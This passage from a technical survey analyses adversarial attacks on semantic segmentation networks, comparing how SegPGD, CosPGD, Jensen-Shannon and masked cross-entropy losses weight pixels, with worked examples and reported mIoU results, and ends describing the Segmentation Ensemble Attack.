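| 6 | 0.125 | 0.161 | 0.095 | 1.4 |
| 11 | 0.250 | 0.292 | 0.207 | 3.2 |
| 16 | 0.375 | 0.404 | 0.341 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 0.475 | 0.482 | 0.466 | 8.6 |

If both probabilities stay fixed, A has more influence than B for the first four iterations, and B has more from the fifth onward. By the last iteration, the method is close to plain PGD.

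In a real attack the probabilities change, which is probably why the early steps help. Suppose they reduce A's probability to 0.55 while B's stays at 0.05. A's unweighted gradient is then 4.5 times as large as before, and at iteration 11 B's weighted gradient is only 0.7 times A's, instead of 3.2 times. A pixel whose prediction the early steps have made uncertain can therefore still contribute noticeably to the update after the weights have evened out.

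SegPGD helps much less with a pixel whose correct class still has probability 0.9 halfway through the attack. It also gives confident and uncertain correct pixels the same weight, $1-\lambda$, so with two classes a pixel at 0.55 still has 45 times the gradient of a pixel at 0.99.

### What the convergence analysis proves

Gu and colleagues analyze why SegPGD should beat PGD at the same number of iterations. They measure progress by the MisRatio, the fraction of pixels that are misclassified, or one minus the pixel accuracy. This matches the attacker's aim better than the loss does, but a higher MisRatio does not guarantee a lower mIoU, the score they use for most of their results.

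Their argument covers only the first step, where $\lambda$ is 0 and the gradient comes from the correct pixels alone. They assume that pixels the model gets wrong without an attack will stay wrong after a small change from either method. PGD uses part of its step on those pixels and SegPGD does not, so SegPGD should flip more of the correct ones.

This is plausible but not a proof. The step raises the total loss of the correct pixels as far as a linear approximation allows, but that may not flip the most pixels. It could lower the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.6 at many pixels and flip none of them.

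For the later steps, Gu and colleagues only repeat that SegPGD gives correct pixels more weight, so its MisRatio should be higher. A higher MisRatio after one step may not last until step $T$, and they give no bound on the error or the number of iterations. Their remaining evidence is measured curves, which show that SegPGD has the higher MisRatio at equal iteration counts and that wrong pixels make up a smaller share of its loss. Their section is better read as an explanation supported by observation than as a mathematical proof of convergence.

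### SegFGSM, the single-step version

With $T=1$, the method reduces to one FGSM step on the correct pixels only, which Gu and colleagues call SegFGSM. Fooled pixels have little chance to revert because no further steps follow. Comparing SegFGSM with FGSM is also nearly a direct test of the first-step argument, although the step is 0.03 instead of the 0.01 used in the iterated attack. The table gives the mIoU in per cent after each attack. The hardened models were adversarially trained with three-step PGD.

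| Model and dataset | Standard, FGSM | Standard, SegFGSM | Hardened, FGSM | Hardened, SegFGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, VOC | 36.76 | 30.80 | 55.33 | 53.98 |
| DeepLabV3, VOC | 37.59 | 31.58 | 46.78 | 43.88 |
| PSPNet, Cityscapes | 43.76 | 38.53 | 57.50 | 56.53 |
| DeepLabV3, Cityscapes | 42.79 | 37.97 | 53.85 | 52.92 |

SegFGSM is stronger in all eight cases, by about 5 to 6 percentage points on the standard models and 1 to 3 on the hardened ones. It leaves out only a minority of pixels, but these can contribute a large share of the gradient. In an image with 93 pixels like A and 7 like B, SegFGSM removes the contribution of the seven misclassified pixels, which make up 42% of the total gradient length.

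The paper gives $\lambda=1$ for SegFGSM, which must be a mistake. Its schedule gives $\lambda(1)=0$, and a value of 1 in the weighted loss would keep only the misclassified pixels. The formula for the first step in the convergence analysis also has the wrong sign, so the step lowers the loss. These errors matter more than usual because Croce and colleagues found no published code and had to re-implement SegPGD from the paper.

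### How much the weights gain over many iterations

For the main experiments, Gu and colleagues trained PSPNet and DeepLabV3 on Pascal VOC and on Cityscapes, once normally and once adversarially with three-step PGD, which gave eight models. They attacked each with PGD and SegPGD at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and a step size of 0.01, for up to 100 iterations. SegPGD reached a lower mIoU in fewer iterations.

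The standard models leave little room for a difference. Plain PGD with 100 iterations already reduces them to 3.37% (PSPNet) and 2.85% (DeepLabV3) on VOC, and to below 0.5% on Cityscapes. Hardened models are a more informative test. For PSPNet on VOC, with four kinds of adversarial training, the mIoU in per cent after 100 iterations was:

| Attack used in training | PGD | SegPGD |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 3 steps | 13.89 | 9.67 |
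| SegPGD, 3 steps | 14.49 | 10.34 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 16.97 | 16.20 |
| SegPGD, 7 steps | 19.23 | 17.03 |

SegPGD's gain over PGD ranges from 0.8 to 4.2 points. On the model in the top row, extending PGD from 40 to 100 iterations lowered the mIoU by 1.95 points, less than half the reduction from switching to SegPGD's weights at 100 iterations. SegPGD therefore does more than reach PGD's result sooner, at least on this model. The gain is smaller on the models trained with seven steps.

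Agnihotri and colleagues also found SegPGD stronger than PGD on DeepLabV3. SegPGD lowered the mIoU to 2.69%, while PGD had stalled at about 7%. But SegPGD did not fully resolve the conflict between pixels. In the example image that PGD relabelled mostly as a single class, SegPGD, like PGD, left correct predictions in the region that really belonged to that class.

### Which part of the schedule matters

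In an ablation, Gu and colleagues compared the growing weight with equal weights for all pixels, constant values of $\lambda$ such as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and $\lambda=0$ throughout. The linear schedule lowered the mIoU most, but all three growing schedules were similarly effective, so the exact shape of the curve seems to matter little. All three end near 1/2, so the ablation does not establish that the weight has to end there. Gu and colleagues left more elaborate schedules to future work.

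In an appendix, Gu and colleagues compare SegPGD with two earlier attacks, DAG (by Xie and colleagues) and MLAttack, on hardened versions of PSPNet and DeepLabV3 trained on VOC. MLAttack combines the loss at the output with a loss at the end of the encoder and a measure of how far the features in several intermediate layers have moved from those of the clean image. Because each of the three needs its own gradient, they gave every attack the same number of gradient passes instead of the same number of updates. SegPGD converged faster than both and left the models with a lower score.

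The comparison with DAG largely repeats the ablation, because Gu and colleagues ran DAG with PGD's step and projection instead of its own update, and they regard DAG as SegPGD with $\lambda=0$ apart from minor differences. *Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (2023) points out that SegPGD, which lacks DAG's target classes, does not constrain how far the attack should destroy the prediction.

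Later work casts some doubt on the claim that $\lambda=0$ fails. The masked cross-entropy of Croce and colleagues also leaves out every misclassified pixel, and Matyasko and colleagues found it stronger on average than SegPGD when both ran for 300 iterations of APGD. Croce and colleagues conjecture that misclassified pixels seldom return to the correct class when the budget is large relative to the model's robustness, because the attack can push them far past the decision boundary. With smaller budgets, many of them stay close to the boundary, so keeping them in the loss becomes more important.

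That conjecture alone does not explain the ablation, since most of the models that Gu and colleagues attacked are weak at 8/255. The optimizer is probably part of the reason. Their PGD takes large fixed steps, which can easily undo a narrow misclassification, whereas APGD shortens its steps as it runs. How much reversion weakens an attack therefore seems to depend on the rest of the attack.

### The case against a hard switch, and for it

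Agnihotri and colleagues, who developed CosPGD as an alternative, rewrite the weight of pixel $i$ in a form equivalent to

$$w_i = 1-|\lambda-e_i|, \qquad e_i = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if the label is correct,}\\ 1 & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

SegPGD gives a correct pixel a weight of $1-\lambda$ and a wrong one a weight of $\lambda$. The CosPGD paper objects that these weights ignore the predicted probabilities and jump when the most probable class changes. At iteration 2 of 20, a pixel that barely crosses the decision boundary loses 97% of its weight. The paper argues that such jumps can make the gradient's direction fluctuate and slow the attack down.

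As evidence, they tracked gradients over 100 iterations on DeepLabV3. The absolute change between iterations grew steadily under SegPGD but stayed stable under CosPGD, and the gradient also changed direction less often under CosPGD. The growth is weak evidence against the hard switch. The jump in weight is largest at the beginning and falls to under 10% by the last of 20 iterations, so if it were the main cause, the changes should shrink over time. PGD has no switch, yet its gradients changed more than CosPGD's, and SegPGD gradually turns into PGD. The absolute change also depends on the size of the gradient, which the sign step discards. The count of direction changes doesn't depend on gradient size, so it is better evidence for CosPGD.

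Agnihotri and colleagues also call the schedule a heuristic remedy that fades out the method's own effect. Under the formula, $\lambda$ is close to 1/2 by the end, so most of the difference from PGD has gone, but it is less clear whether this does any harm. Matyasko and colleagues' attack, TsallisPGD, also begins by favouring confident correct pixels and shifts the balance as it runs. They compared six schedules on validation data, some ending at plain cross-entropy and others short of it, and the schedule with the best average rank ended at plain cross-entropy. Their loss differs from SegPGD's, but the result suggests that returning to equal treatment can be useful.

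SegPGD is hard to apply to optical flow and image restoration because it must classify each pixel as correct or incorrect. A predicted flow vector or colour value is almost never exactly right, so a strict comparison marks nearly every pixel as incorrect. All those pixels then share the weight $\lambda$, and the attack reduces to PGD with a wasted first iteration. Any other split requires an arbitrary threshold for what counts as correct.

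The case for SegPGD's simpler rule is stronger within segmentation. The rule has no settings to tune beyond those of PGD, and it applies to any model that outputs class scores. Its disadvantage against CosPGD also shrinks or disappears in long attacks. Agnihotri and colleagues ran both with APGD on an adversarially trained UPerNet, another segmentation network, at a budget of 8/255. After ten iterations CosPGD was slightly ahead, having reduced the mIoU to 43.73%, compared with 44.46% for SegPGD. After 300 iterations SegPGD had reduced it to 38.69% and CosPGD to 39.52%.

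## CosPGD: weighting each pixel by how well its prediction matches the label

CosPGD replaces SegPGD's split into correct and wrong pixels with a continuous score, the cosine similarity between a pixel's predicted class probabilities and its label. Agnihotri and colleagues posted the attack in 2023 and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. They wanted it to spread errors more evenly over the image. In segmentation, that means changing predictions that are still correct instead of increasing the model's confidence in predictions that are already wrong.

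### From class scores to a weight

The attack starts, like PGD, from the clean image plus random noise within the epsilon-ball. Each iteration has five steps:

1. Run the model on the current image and apply softmax to each pixel's logits, which gives a vector $p$ of class probabilities.
2. Write the pixel's label as a one-hot vector $y$, with a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class.
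3. Compute the cosine similarity of the two vectors.
4. Multiply the pixel's cross-entropy by this cosine and add up the results over all pixels.
5. Take the same sign step and projection as in SegPGD.

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Since $y$ contains a single 1, it simplifies to

$$\cos(p,y) = \frac{p\cdot y}{\|p\|_2\,\|y\|_2} = \frac{p_y}{\|p\|_2}.$$

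If a model gives three classes the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the weight is 0.88 when the first class is the true one, 0.44 when the second is and 0.15 when the third is. The weight is 1 when all the probability is on the true class and 0 when none of it is. With $\ell_i$ for the cross-entropy at pixel $i$, the untargeted update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x \sum_i \cos(p_i,y_i)\,\ell_i\Big).$$

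The cosine also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong classes. Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.4. If one wrong class has the other 0.6, the pixel is misclassified and its weight is 0.55. If 20 wrong classes share the 0.6 equally, the pixel is classified correctly and its weight is 0.95. Using $p_y$ as the weight would give both pixels 0.4.

A misclassified pixel never has a weight above 0.707, because at least one wrong class is as probable as the true one, which makes $\|p\|_2$ at least $\sqrt2\,p_y$. A weight below 0.707 guarantees that the pixel is misclassified only when there are two classes. With three classes, a pixel whose true class has probability 0.34 and whose other classes each have 0.33 is classified correctly but has a weight of 0.59.

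Unlike SegPGD, CosPGD has no schedule for its weights. In the software package that Agnihotri and colleagues released, the function that computes CosPGD's weights doesn't take the current iteration or the total number of iterations as inputs, as SegPGD's does. Stopping a CosPGD run early therefore gives the same attack as planning a shorter one. The weighting adds little computation, since each iteration still takes one forward and one backward pass, and the cosine needs only a few operations per pixel and class.

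### How the weight changes the balance between pixels

In the running two-class example, pixel A has a true-class probability of 0.9 and gets a weight of 0.994, while pixel B has a probability of 0.05 and gets a weight of 0.053. If the attacker treats these weights as constants when computing the gradient, the weighting reduces B's contribution from 9.5 times A's to half of A's. The table extends the calculation to other probabilities.

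| True-class probability | Cosine weight | Gradient length, PGD | Gradient length, CosPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 0.90 | 0.994 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| 0.70 | 0.919 | 0.424 | 0.390 |
| 0.50 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.500 |
| 0.30 | 0.394 | 0.990 | 0.390 |
| 0.10 | 0.110 | 1.273 | 0.141 |
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 1.344 | 0.071 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 1.400 | 0.014 |

The last column is symmetric. With two classes and constant weights, the gradient length is

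$$\frac{\sqrt2\;p_y(1-p_y)}{\sqrt{p_y^2+(1-p_y)^2}},$$

which does not change if $p_y$ and $1-p_y$ trade places. It is largest at the decision boundary. A pixel that the attack has only just fooled therefore keeps almost all its influence, so the attack goes on pushing it away from the boundary and lets go gradually as the wrong prediction becomes more confident. SegPGD's growing weight on wrong pixels also guards against pixels slipping back, but it applies equally to those near the boundary and those far beyond it.

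CosPGD differs most from PGD late in an attack. If the model misclassifies 99 pixels, each with a true-class probability of 0.0001, and still classifies one correctly at 0.9, the gradient lengths of the 99 misclassified pixels add up to about 990 times that of the correct pixel under PGD. Under CosPGD, the correct pixel's gradient is ten times as long as those of the other 99 combined.

Holding the weights constant is equivalent, with two classes, to running PGD on a different loss:

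$$\tilde\ell(p_y)=\int_{p_y}^{1}\frac{dq}{\sqrt{q^2+(1-q)^2}}.$$

The derivative of this loss is the cosine times the derivative of cross-entropy. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, but this loss never exceeds 1.25, so an attack can gain very little from a pixel that is already confidently wrong. The next table shows this loss applied to the earlier example, in which every change affects A and B equally but in opposite directions.

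| State | $p_y$ at A | $p_y$ at B | Summed cross-entropy | Summed $\tilde\ell$ | Misclassified pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.05 | 3.10 | 1.30 | 1 |
| After following PGD's gradient | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.63 | 1.26 | 1 |
| After moving the other way | 0.42 | 0.39 | 1.80 | 1.51 | 2 |

The new loss ranks the states more usefully. An attacker who follows it in small steps lowers A and raises B until both reach about 0.41, where the two pixels' contributions to the gradient cancel and both pixels are wrong.

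The cosine weight does little to help the attack on correct pixels that the model is very confident about. It reduces the influence of wrong pixels, but it is never larger than 1, so it can't enlarge the tiny gradient of a pixel whose correct class has a probability of 0.99. A pixel at 0.55 has 35 times that gradient under CosPGD, compared with 45 times under PGD. An attack can therefore still focus on uncertain pixels in its early steps and leave the confident ones for later.

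How much the weights matter also depends on the norm. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget, they matter only for colour values that affect several outputs. With an $\ell_2$ budget, they also change how the step is divided across the image. If A and B depend on separate parts of the image and the network responds equally strongly in both, A's part accounts for 1% of the step's squared length in PGD and 80% in CosPGD.

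### SegPGD as the same weight with a hard threshold

Agnihotri and colleagues present SegPGD as a discrete form of the same idea. In their notation, SegPGD weights each pixel by $1-|\lambda-e_i|$, where $e_i$ is the pixel's binary error. At the first iteration $\lambda$ is 0, so the weight is $1-e_i$. Replacing $e_i$ with the continuous error $1-\cos(p_i,y_i)$ gives $\cos(p_i,y_i)$, the weight in CosPGD.

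Replacing the softmax output with a one-hot vector for the most probable class also turns CosPGD into SegPGD with $\lambda=0$, because the cosine is then exactly 1 for a correct pixel and 0 for a wrong one. The match is looser in later iterations, since SegPGD raises the weight of wrong pixels towards 1/2 and CosPGD has no comparable schedule.

The two attacks also become similar without any such replacement when the network is very confident. Multiplying all logits by 10 leaves every predicted label unchanged but moves A's weight almost exactly to 1 and B's to 0. The advantage of a smooth weight therefore depends on the model giving intermediate probabilities to a fair number of pixels. Two models that label an image identically can respond quite differently to the attack if one is more confident.

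### The targeted version

For a targeted attack, $y^{\text{tgt}}$ holds the one-hot vectors of the classes the attacker wants, and $\ell_i^{\text{tgt}}$ is the cross-entropy to them. A pixel that already matches its target needs no more work, so the weight becomes one minus the cosine, and the attacker goes down the loss:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t - \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x \sum_i \big(1-\cos(p_i,y_i^{\text{tgt}})\big)\,\ell_i^{\text{tgt}}\Big).$$

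The weight matters less in the targeted attack than in the untargeted one, because the gradient of cross-entropy already shrinks as a pixel's prediction nears the target. With two classes, a pixel whose target class has a probability of 0.05 counts 9.5 times as much under targeted PGD as one at 0.9. The CosPGD weight, treated as a constant, raises that ratio to about 1,500. CosPGD has no cut-off, but its weight has already fallen to 0.05 at a confidence of 0.75, where Metzen and colleagues set theirs.

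A pixel whose prediction is near its target has almost no influence on the update, so changes driven by other pixels can move its prediction away from the target. Its influence grows again as this happens, so later iterations can correct the drift, but the attack may end first.

### Whether the gradient passes through the cosine

The cosine depends on the prediction, which depends on the image. An attacker can treat the cosine as a fixed number during each backward pass, as in the calculations above, or differentiate it along with the cross-entropy, which gives a different attack. Agnihotri and colleagues write the formula with the gradient operator in front of the whole product, which, taken literally, means that the cosine is differentiated too.

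A calculation for two classes, which is independent of their paper, shows how they differ. The product to be increased at each pixel is

$$\cos(p,y)\,\ell = \frac{-\,p_y\ln p_y}{\sqrt{p_y^2+(1-p_y)^2}}.$$

The product of the cosine and the cross-entropy is zero when $p_y$ is 1, peaks at 0.51 when $p_y$ is about 0.415, and falls towards zero as $p_y$ approaches 0. When a pixel's $p_y$ is far below 0.415, lowering it further shrinks the cosine faster than it raises the cross-entropy, so the attacker increases the product by making the true class more probable. Pixel B contributes 0.16 at its current $p_y$ of 0.05 and would contribute three times as much at 0.415. Its gradient now points towards the correct class and has a length of 0.151, compared with 0.139 for pixel A.

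This does not always harm the attack. In the example where A and B respond equally and oppositely, raising B also lowers A, and both versions end with the two pixels at about 0.41. The outcome changes if A starts at 0.99:

| Starting probabilities | Cosine held constant | Gradient through the cosine |
|---|---|---|
| A 0.90, B 0.05 | both near 0.41, two wrong | both near 0.41, two wrong |
| A 0.99, B 0.05 | A rises and B falls, one wrong | A near 0.79 and B near 0.58, none wrong |

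In the second row, no change can make both pixels wrong because the prediction for A is too confident. The attack keeps the existing error when the weights are constant, but undoes it to make both predictions less certain when the gradient passes through the cosine.

More classes make the problem worse in principle. With the 21 classes of Pascal VOC, the product is largest when the true class has a probability of about 0.19 and each other class about 0.04, so the model still classifies the pixel correctly. An attack that could set every prediction freely would therefore produce a segmentation that is very uncertain but correct at every pixel. Real attacks have much less freedom. If only one wrong class competes with the true one, the product peaks when the true class has a probability of about 0.415, and the pixel stays misclassified.

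It is unclear from the published descriptions whether the reported results came from the version that treats the cosine as a constant or the one that differentiates through it. In the abstract of the conference version, Agnihotri and colleagues call the scaling "smooth and fully differentiable", which makes differentiating through the cosine possible but does not require it. The documentation of their package lists a function that scales the loss using the predictions and labels, but does not specify whether the cosine counts as a constant. The near-total failures they report on an undefended model are easier to explain if it does, though this is only weak evidence. Anyone re-implementing the attack from the paper would need to check the code, since the two versions differ by a single instruction to stop the gradient.

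### What smooth weights guarantee

Agnihotri and colleagues support their design with a proposition that a small change in the prediction can cause only a small change in the weight. In the two-class case, if $p_y$ falls from 0.501 to 0.499, the predicted label changes and SegPGD's weight jumps, but the cosine only drops from 0.709 to 0.706. The cosine's steepest slope is about 1.6, so a change of one percentage point in $p_y$ never moves the weight by more than about 0.016.

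The proposition does not prove that CosPGD fools more pixels than SegPGD or needs fewer iterations. Smoothness alone can't make an attack strong, because plain PGD stalls even though its weights are all equal to 1 and therefore perfectly smooth. Smooth weights also don't guarantee smooth updates under an $\ell_\infty$ budget. The sign step turns a gradient entry of +0.0001 into a move of $+\alpha$ and one of −0.0001 into a move of $-\alpha$, so a tiny change in weight can reverse the direction a colour value moves.

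The gradients that Agnihotri and colleagues tracked on DeepLabV3 are more direct evidence about the updates. However, these gradients may change less in absolute terms under CosPGD largely because they are smaller. At a pixel with a true-class probability of 0.05, the cosine shrinks the gradient by a factor of 19. As the attack fools more pixels, the absolute changes between iterations would shrink by a similar factor, even if the gradient's direction varied as much as before.

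CosPGD's lower count of direction changes fits the idea that it works steadily on the pixels that remain correct, but CosPGD differs from SegPGD in several ways. Its weights are smooth, follow no schedule, and stay close to zero on confidently wrong pixels until the end. To isolate the effect of smoothness, one would have to compare CosPGD with a version that has a hard threshold but the same average weight on wrong pixels.

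### Results on undefended models

The clearest result is on DeepLabV3, the network on which PGD stalled. Agnihotri and colleagues measured these scores on Pascal VOC after 40 iterations, at a budget of about 8/255:

| Attack | mIoU in per cent |
|---|---|
| PGD | 6.79 |
| SegPGD | 2.69 |
| CosPGD | 0.08 |

At an mIoU of 0.08%, the model segments almost nothing correctly in any class. The IoUs of all 21 classes add up to only 1.7%, so no class can have an IoU above that. With SegPGD's mIoU of 2.69%, one class could still have an IoU of 56%.

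The gap comes from how the attacks weight the pixels, since PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD attacked the same model with the same budget and step size. More iterations or a better optimizer do not explain it, since neither PGD nor APGD brought this model below 5% even after 100 iterations.

The size of the gap may be specific to this network. On the same dataset, plain PGD reduced Gu and colleagues' normally trained DeepLabV3 to 2.85%, about as low as SegPGD took this one. Switching to another trained copy of the same architecture can therefore change the score as much as switching from PGD to SegPGD.

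Other undefended models leave less room to improve on PGD. Forty iterations of plain PGD already reduce SegFormer's mIoU to 0.37%, so a better attack can have a clear advantage only with fewer iterations or a smaller budget. An attack that is stronger in the first few iterations still saves computation, even if both attacks end near zero.

An undefended network is useless under attack whether its final mIoU is 7% or 0.08%. The difference matters more when testing a defence, because a stalled attack can make a weak defence look strong.

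## Attack losses that fade on pixels already misclassified

SegPGD and CosPGD multiply the cross-entropy loss by a weight. An attacker can get a similar effect by replacing cross-entropy with a loss whose gradient shrinks as a pixel's true-class probability falls. Such a loss has no separate weight, so the attacker doesn't have to decide whether to differentiate through it, as they do with CosPGD's cosine.

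One application of the chain rule covers every loss that depends only on $p_y$, the probability of the true class. If $g(p_y)$ is such a loss, its gradient with respect to the logits is

$$\nabla_u\, g(p_y) = w(p_y)\,\nabla_u L_{\text{CE}}, \qquad w(p_y) = -p_y\, g'(p_y).$$

The factor $p_y$ comes from softmax, which is nearly flat where the probability is close to zero, so lowering the logit of an unlikely class hardly changes its probability. The slope of cross-entropy is $-1/p_y$, which cancels this factor and gives every pixel a weight of 1. If the slope of a loss grows more slowly than $1/p_y$ as $p_y$ approaches zero, the weight falls to zero on confidently misclassified pixels.

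### The Jensen-Shannon loss

Croce and colleagues propose the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here the two distributions are the prediction $p$ and the one-hot label $y$. With $m=(p+y)/2$ for their average,

$$D_{\text{JS}} = \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(y\,\|\,m), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(a\,\|\,b)=\sum_k a_k\ln\frac{a_k}{b_k}.$$

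Every wrong class $k$ contributes $p_k \ln 2$ to the first divergence, so only the total probability of the wrong classes matters. The expression therefore reduces to

$$\ell_{\text{JS}}(p_y)=\ln 2+\tfrac12\big[p_y\ln p_y-(1+p_y)\ln(1+p_y)\big].$$

This loss is 0 when the model is certain of the true class and approaches $\ln 2$, or 0.69, as $p_y$ goes to zero. No single pixel can dominate the sum, as it can with cross-entropy. The weight is

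$$w_{\text{JS}}(p_y)=\tfrac12\,p_y\ln\frac{1+p_y}{p_y}.$$

As $p_y$ shrinks, the logarithm grows without limit, but too slowly to offset the factor $p_y$ in front of it. When $p_y$ falls from 0.05 to 0.0001, the logarithm triples from 3.0 to 9.2, but the weight drops from 0.076 to 0.0005.

The weight fades quite slowly. In the running two-class example, pixel A (correct, with a true-class probability of 0.9) has a weight of 0.336 and pixel B (misclassified, at 0.05) has a weight of 0.076. With these weights, B's gradient is 2.2 times as long as A's, which is a large improvement on 9.5 times under cross-entropy, but B still has more influence. If every change to the image affects the two pixels equally and oppositely, an attacker who follows the Jensen-Shannon gradient still moves A away from being misclassified. With A at 0.9, A would have the longer gradient only if B's probability fell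 below about 0.017.

The loss helps more when the model is more confident in its wrong predictions. In the earlier example, with 99 confidently misclassified pixels and one correct pixel at probability 0.9, the gradient lengths of the 99 pixels add up to about 1.4 times the correct pixel's, compared with 990 times under cross-entropy.

With two classes, the Jensen-Shannon gradient is largest at a true-class probability of about 0.32, where the pixel is already narrowly misclassified. Such pixels can easily revert to the correct class, and this loss keeps pushing them away from the decision boundary. This fits Croce and colleagues' conjecture that the loss works best at small perturbation budgets.

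### Why the same fading can hurt in classification

In classification, a gradient that vanishes on very wrong predictions can hinder targeted attacks but not untargeted ones. An untargeted attack has already succeeded by the time the true class's probability $p_y$ is near zero, so the vanishing gradient does not hinder it. A targeted attack often starts with a tiny probability for the target class and has to raise it. If that probability is 0.0001, the Jensen-Shannon gradient is about 2,000 times smaller than the cross-entropy gradient, and plain gradient steps would barely change the input.

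PGD on a classifier mostly avoids this problem because a classifier has only one output and the sign step discards the gradient's length. The attack fails only if the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein found this with cross-entropy when the true class had a probability close to 1, the opposite extreme from a misclassified pixel. On one defended CIFAR-10 classifier, almost every gradient entry was zero, and PGD was ineffective until they divided the logits by a constant.

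Training lacks this protection because one set of weights has to work for many images at once. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, trained classifiers with the mean absolute error, which is $2-2p_y$ and also fades on very wrong predictions. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the best test accuracy with this loss was 38.29% over 2,000 passes through the data, while training with cross-entropy reached 39.92% after seven passes.

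In a targeted attack on a segmentation model, such a loss fades on the wrong pixels, since those furthest from the target have the least influence. Even so, Croce and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon loss in a targeted attack meant to turn a whole scene into "grass" or "sky", and it was highly successful on an undefended model at a budget of 2/255.

### Masked cross-entropy

A more drastic remedy is to ignore misclassified pixels altogether. Masked cross-entropy is

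$$\ell_{\text{MCE}} = \begin{cases}-\ln p_y & \text{if the label is correct,}\\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong,}\end{cases}$$

which is the loss SegPGD uses in its first iteration. Its weakness, as with SegPGD at $\lambda=0$, is that fooled pixels can slip back into the correct class.

The mask also interferes with APGD, which halves its step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint have raised the loss. When the attack pushes a pixel from $p_y=0.55$ to 0.45, its cross-entropy rises from 0.60 to 0.80, but its masked loss drops to 0. Such drops would make APGD shorten its steps and return to an earlier point with fewer misclassified pixels. Croce and colleagues therefore apply the mask only when they compute the gradient.

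APGD then compares values of plain cross-entropy, which brings back a weaker form of the original problem. In the two-pixel example, the summed cross-entropy is 4.63 when only B is wrong and 1.80 when both pixels are. An optimizer that returns to the point with the highest sum would therefore choose the image with only B wrong, even though the attack was less successful there. The gradient no longer pushes the attack toward such images, so the harm is probably much smaller than under plain PGD.

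### Why mIoU needs a substitute

None of these losses gives extra weight to rare classes, although mIoU counts every class equally. An attacker who wants to lower mIoU can't simply treat each image separately, because benchmarks add up pixel counts over the whole test set before computing each class's IoU. Suppose the set contains 1,000 pedestrian pixels. If the model never labels anything else as a pedestrian, making it miss one more of them lowers the class's IoU by 1/1,000. If it wrongly labels 3,000 pixels in other images as pedestrian, the same miss lowers the IoU by only 1/4,000. How much an error in one image lowers mIoU thus depends on the errors in all the others, and Croce and colleagues consider it impractical to optimize all the perturbations together.

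They use an upper bound instead. For class $c$, let $TP_c$ be the number of its pixels that the model labels correctly, $FN_c$ the number it misses, and $FP_c$ the number of other pixels it wrongly assigns to the class. Leaving $FP_c$ out of the denominator can only make the ratio larger, so

$$\text{mIoU}=\frac1K\sum_{c=1}^{K}\frac{TP_c}{TP_c+FN_c+FP_c}\;\le\;\frac1K\sum_{c=1}^{K}\frac{TP_c}{N_c}, \qquad N_c = TP_c+FN_c.$$

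The right-hand side is the class-balanced accuracy, the share of correct pixels within each class, averaged over the classes. No attack can change $N_c$, the number of pixels whose true class is $c$. Each correct pixel therefore adds a fixed amount, $1/(K N_c)$, regardless of what happens in other images, so the attacker can work on one image at a time.

A hypothetical test set has 90 road pixels and 10 pedestrian pixels. Under attack, the model labels 70 road pixels and 4 pedestrian pixels correctly and mislabels the rest as the other class.

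| Class | $TP$ | $FN$ | $FP$ | IoU | Accuracy within the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 70 | 20 | 6 | 72.9% | 77.8% |
| Pedestrian | 4 | 6 | 20 | 13.3% | 40.0% |
| Mean | | | | 43.1% | 58.9% |

The mIoU of 43.1% lies below the bound of 58.9%, and the gap comes entirely from the false positives. Fooling one more pedestrian pixel lowers the balanced accuracy by 5 points, nine times as much as fooling one more road pixel. The class-balanced version of masked cross-entropy follows this logic and weights each pixel in inverse proportion to the size of its class:

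$$\ell_{\text{MCE-Bal}}=\frac{1}{N_y}\,\ell_{\text{MCE}}.$$

The bound exaggerates how much rare classes matter. In the example, misclassifying one more pedestrian pixel lowers the actual mIoU by 2.0 points, and misclassifying one more road pixel lowers it by 0.7. The ratio is about 3, whereas the bound implies 9, because every road pixel that the model mistakes for a pedestrian also lowers the pedestrian IoU. Reducing the balanced accuracy to zero also reduces the mIoU to zero, but until then the attacker is lowering an upper bound that may be well above the actual mIoU.

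### The Segmentation Ensemble Attack

The losses succeed on different images and at different budgets, so Croce and colleagues combine them in the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA). It attacks every image three times for 300 iterations, once with each of the Jensen-Shannon loss, masked cross-entropy and class-balanced masked cross-entropy. The first version of the paper, *Robust Semantic Segmentation* (2023), used four runs, with the Jensen-Shannon loss, masked cross-entropy, SegPGD's weighted loss and a masked spherical loss, which divides the true class's logit by the length of the whole logit vector. The division makes the loss independent of the scale of the logits, which may make it more comparable across pixels. That version left out plain cross-entropy and CosPGD's loss, because adding them lowered neither accuracy nor mIoU by more than 0.1 points.

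For pixel accuracy, SEA keeps the perturbation that leaves the fewest correct pixels in each image. This is a legitimate worst case, since a white-box attacker can run all the attacks and choose the best result. The same rule may not find the lowest mIoU, because that score depends on all the images together. Three perturbations for each of 1,000 images give $3^{1000}$ combinations, which is too many to check. The later version therefore uses a greedy search, which changes the choice for one image at a time and keeps the change if it lowers the mIoU of the set.

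SEA also changes the optimizer. The combined worst case was much lower than any single attack's result, which suggested that APGD was getting stuck whatever loss it used. Larger budgets did reduce accuracy further, so the gradients still carried useful information. Croce and colleagues therefore start each run with a larger budget than the attack may finally use:

| Stage | Iterations | Budget | Example for a final budget of 8/255 |
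|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | $2\varepsilon$ | 16/255 |
| 2 | 90 | $1.5\varepsilon$ | 12/255 |
| 3 | 120 | $\varepsilon$ | 8/255 |

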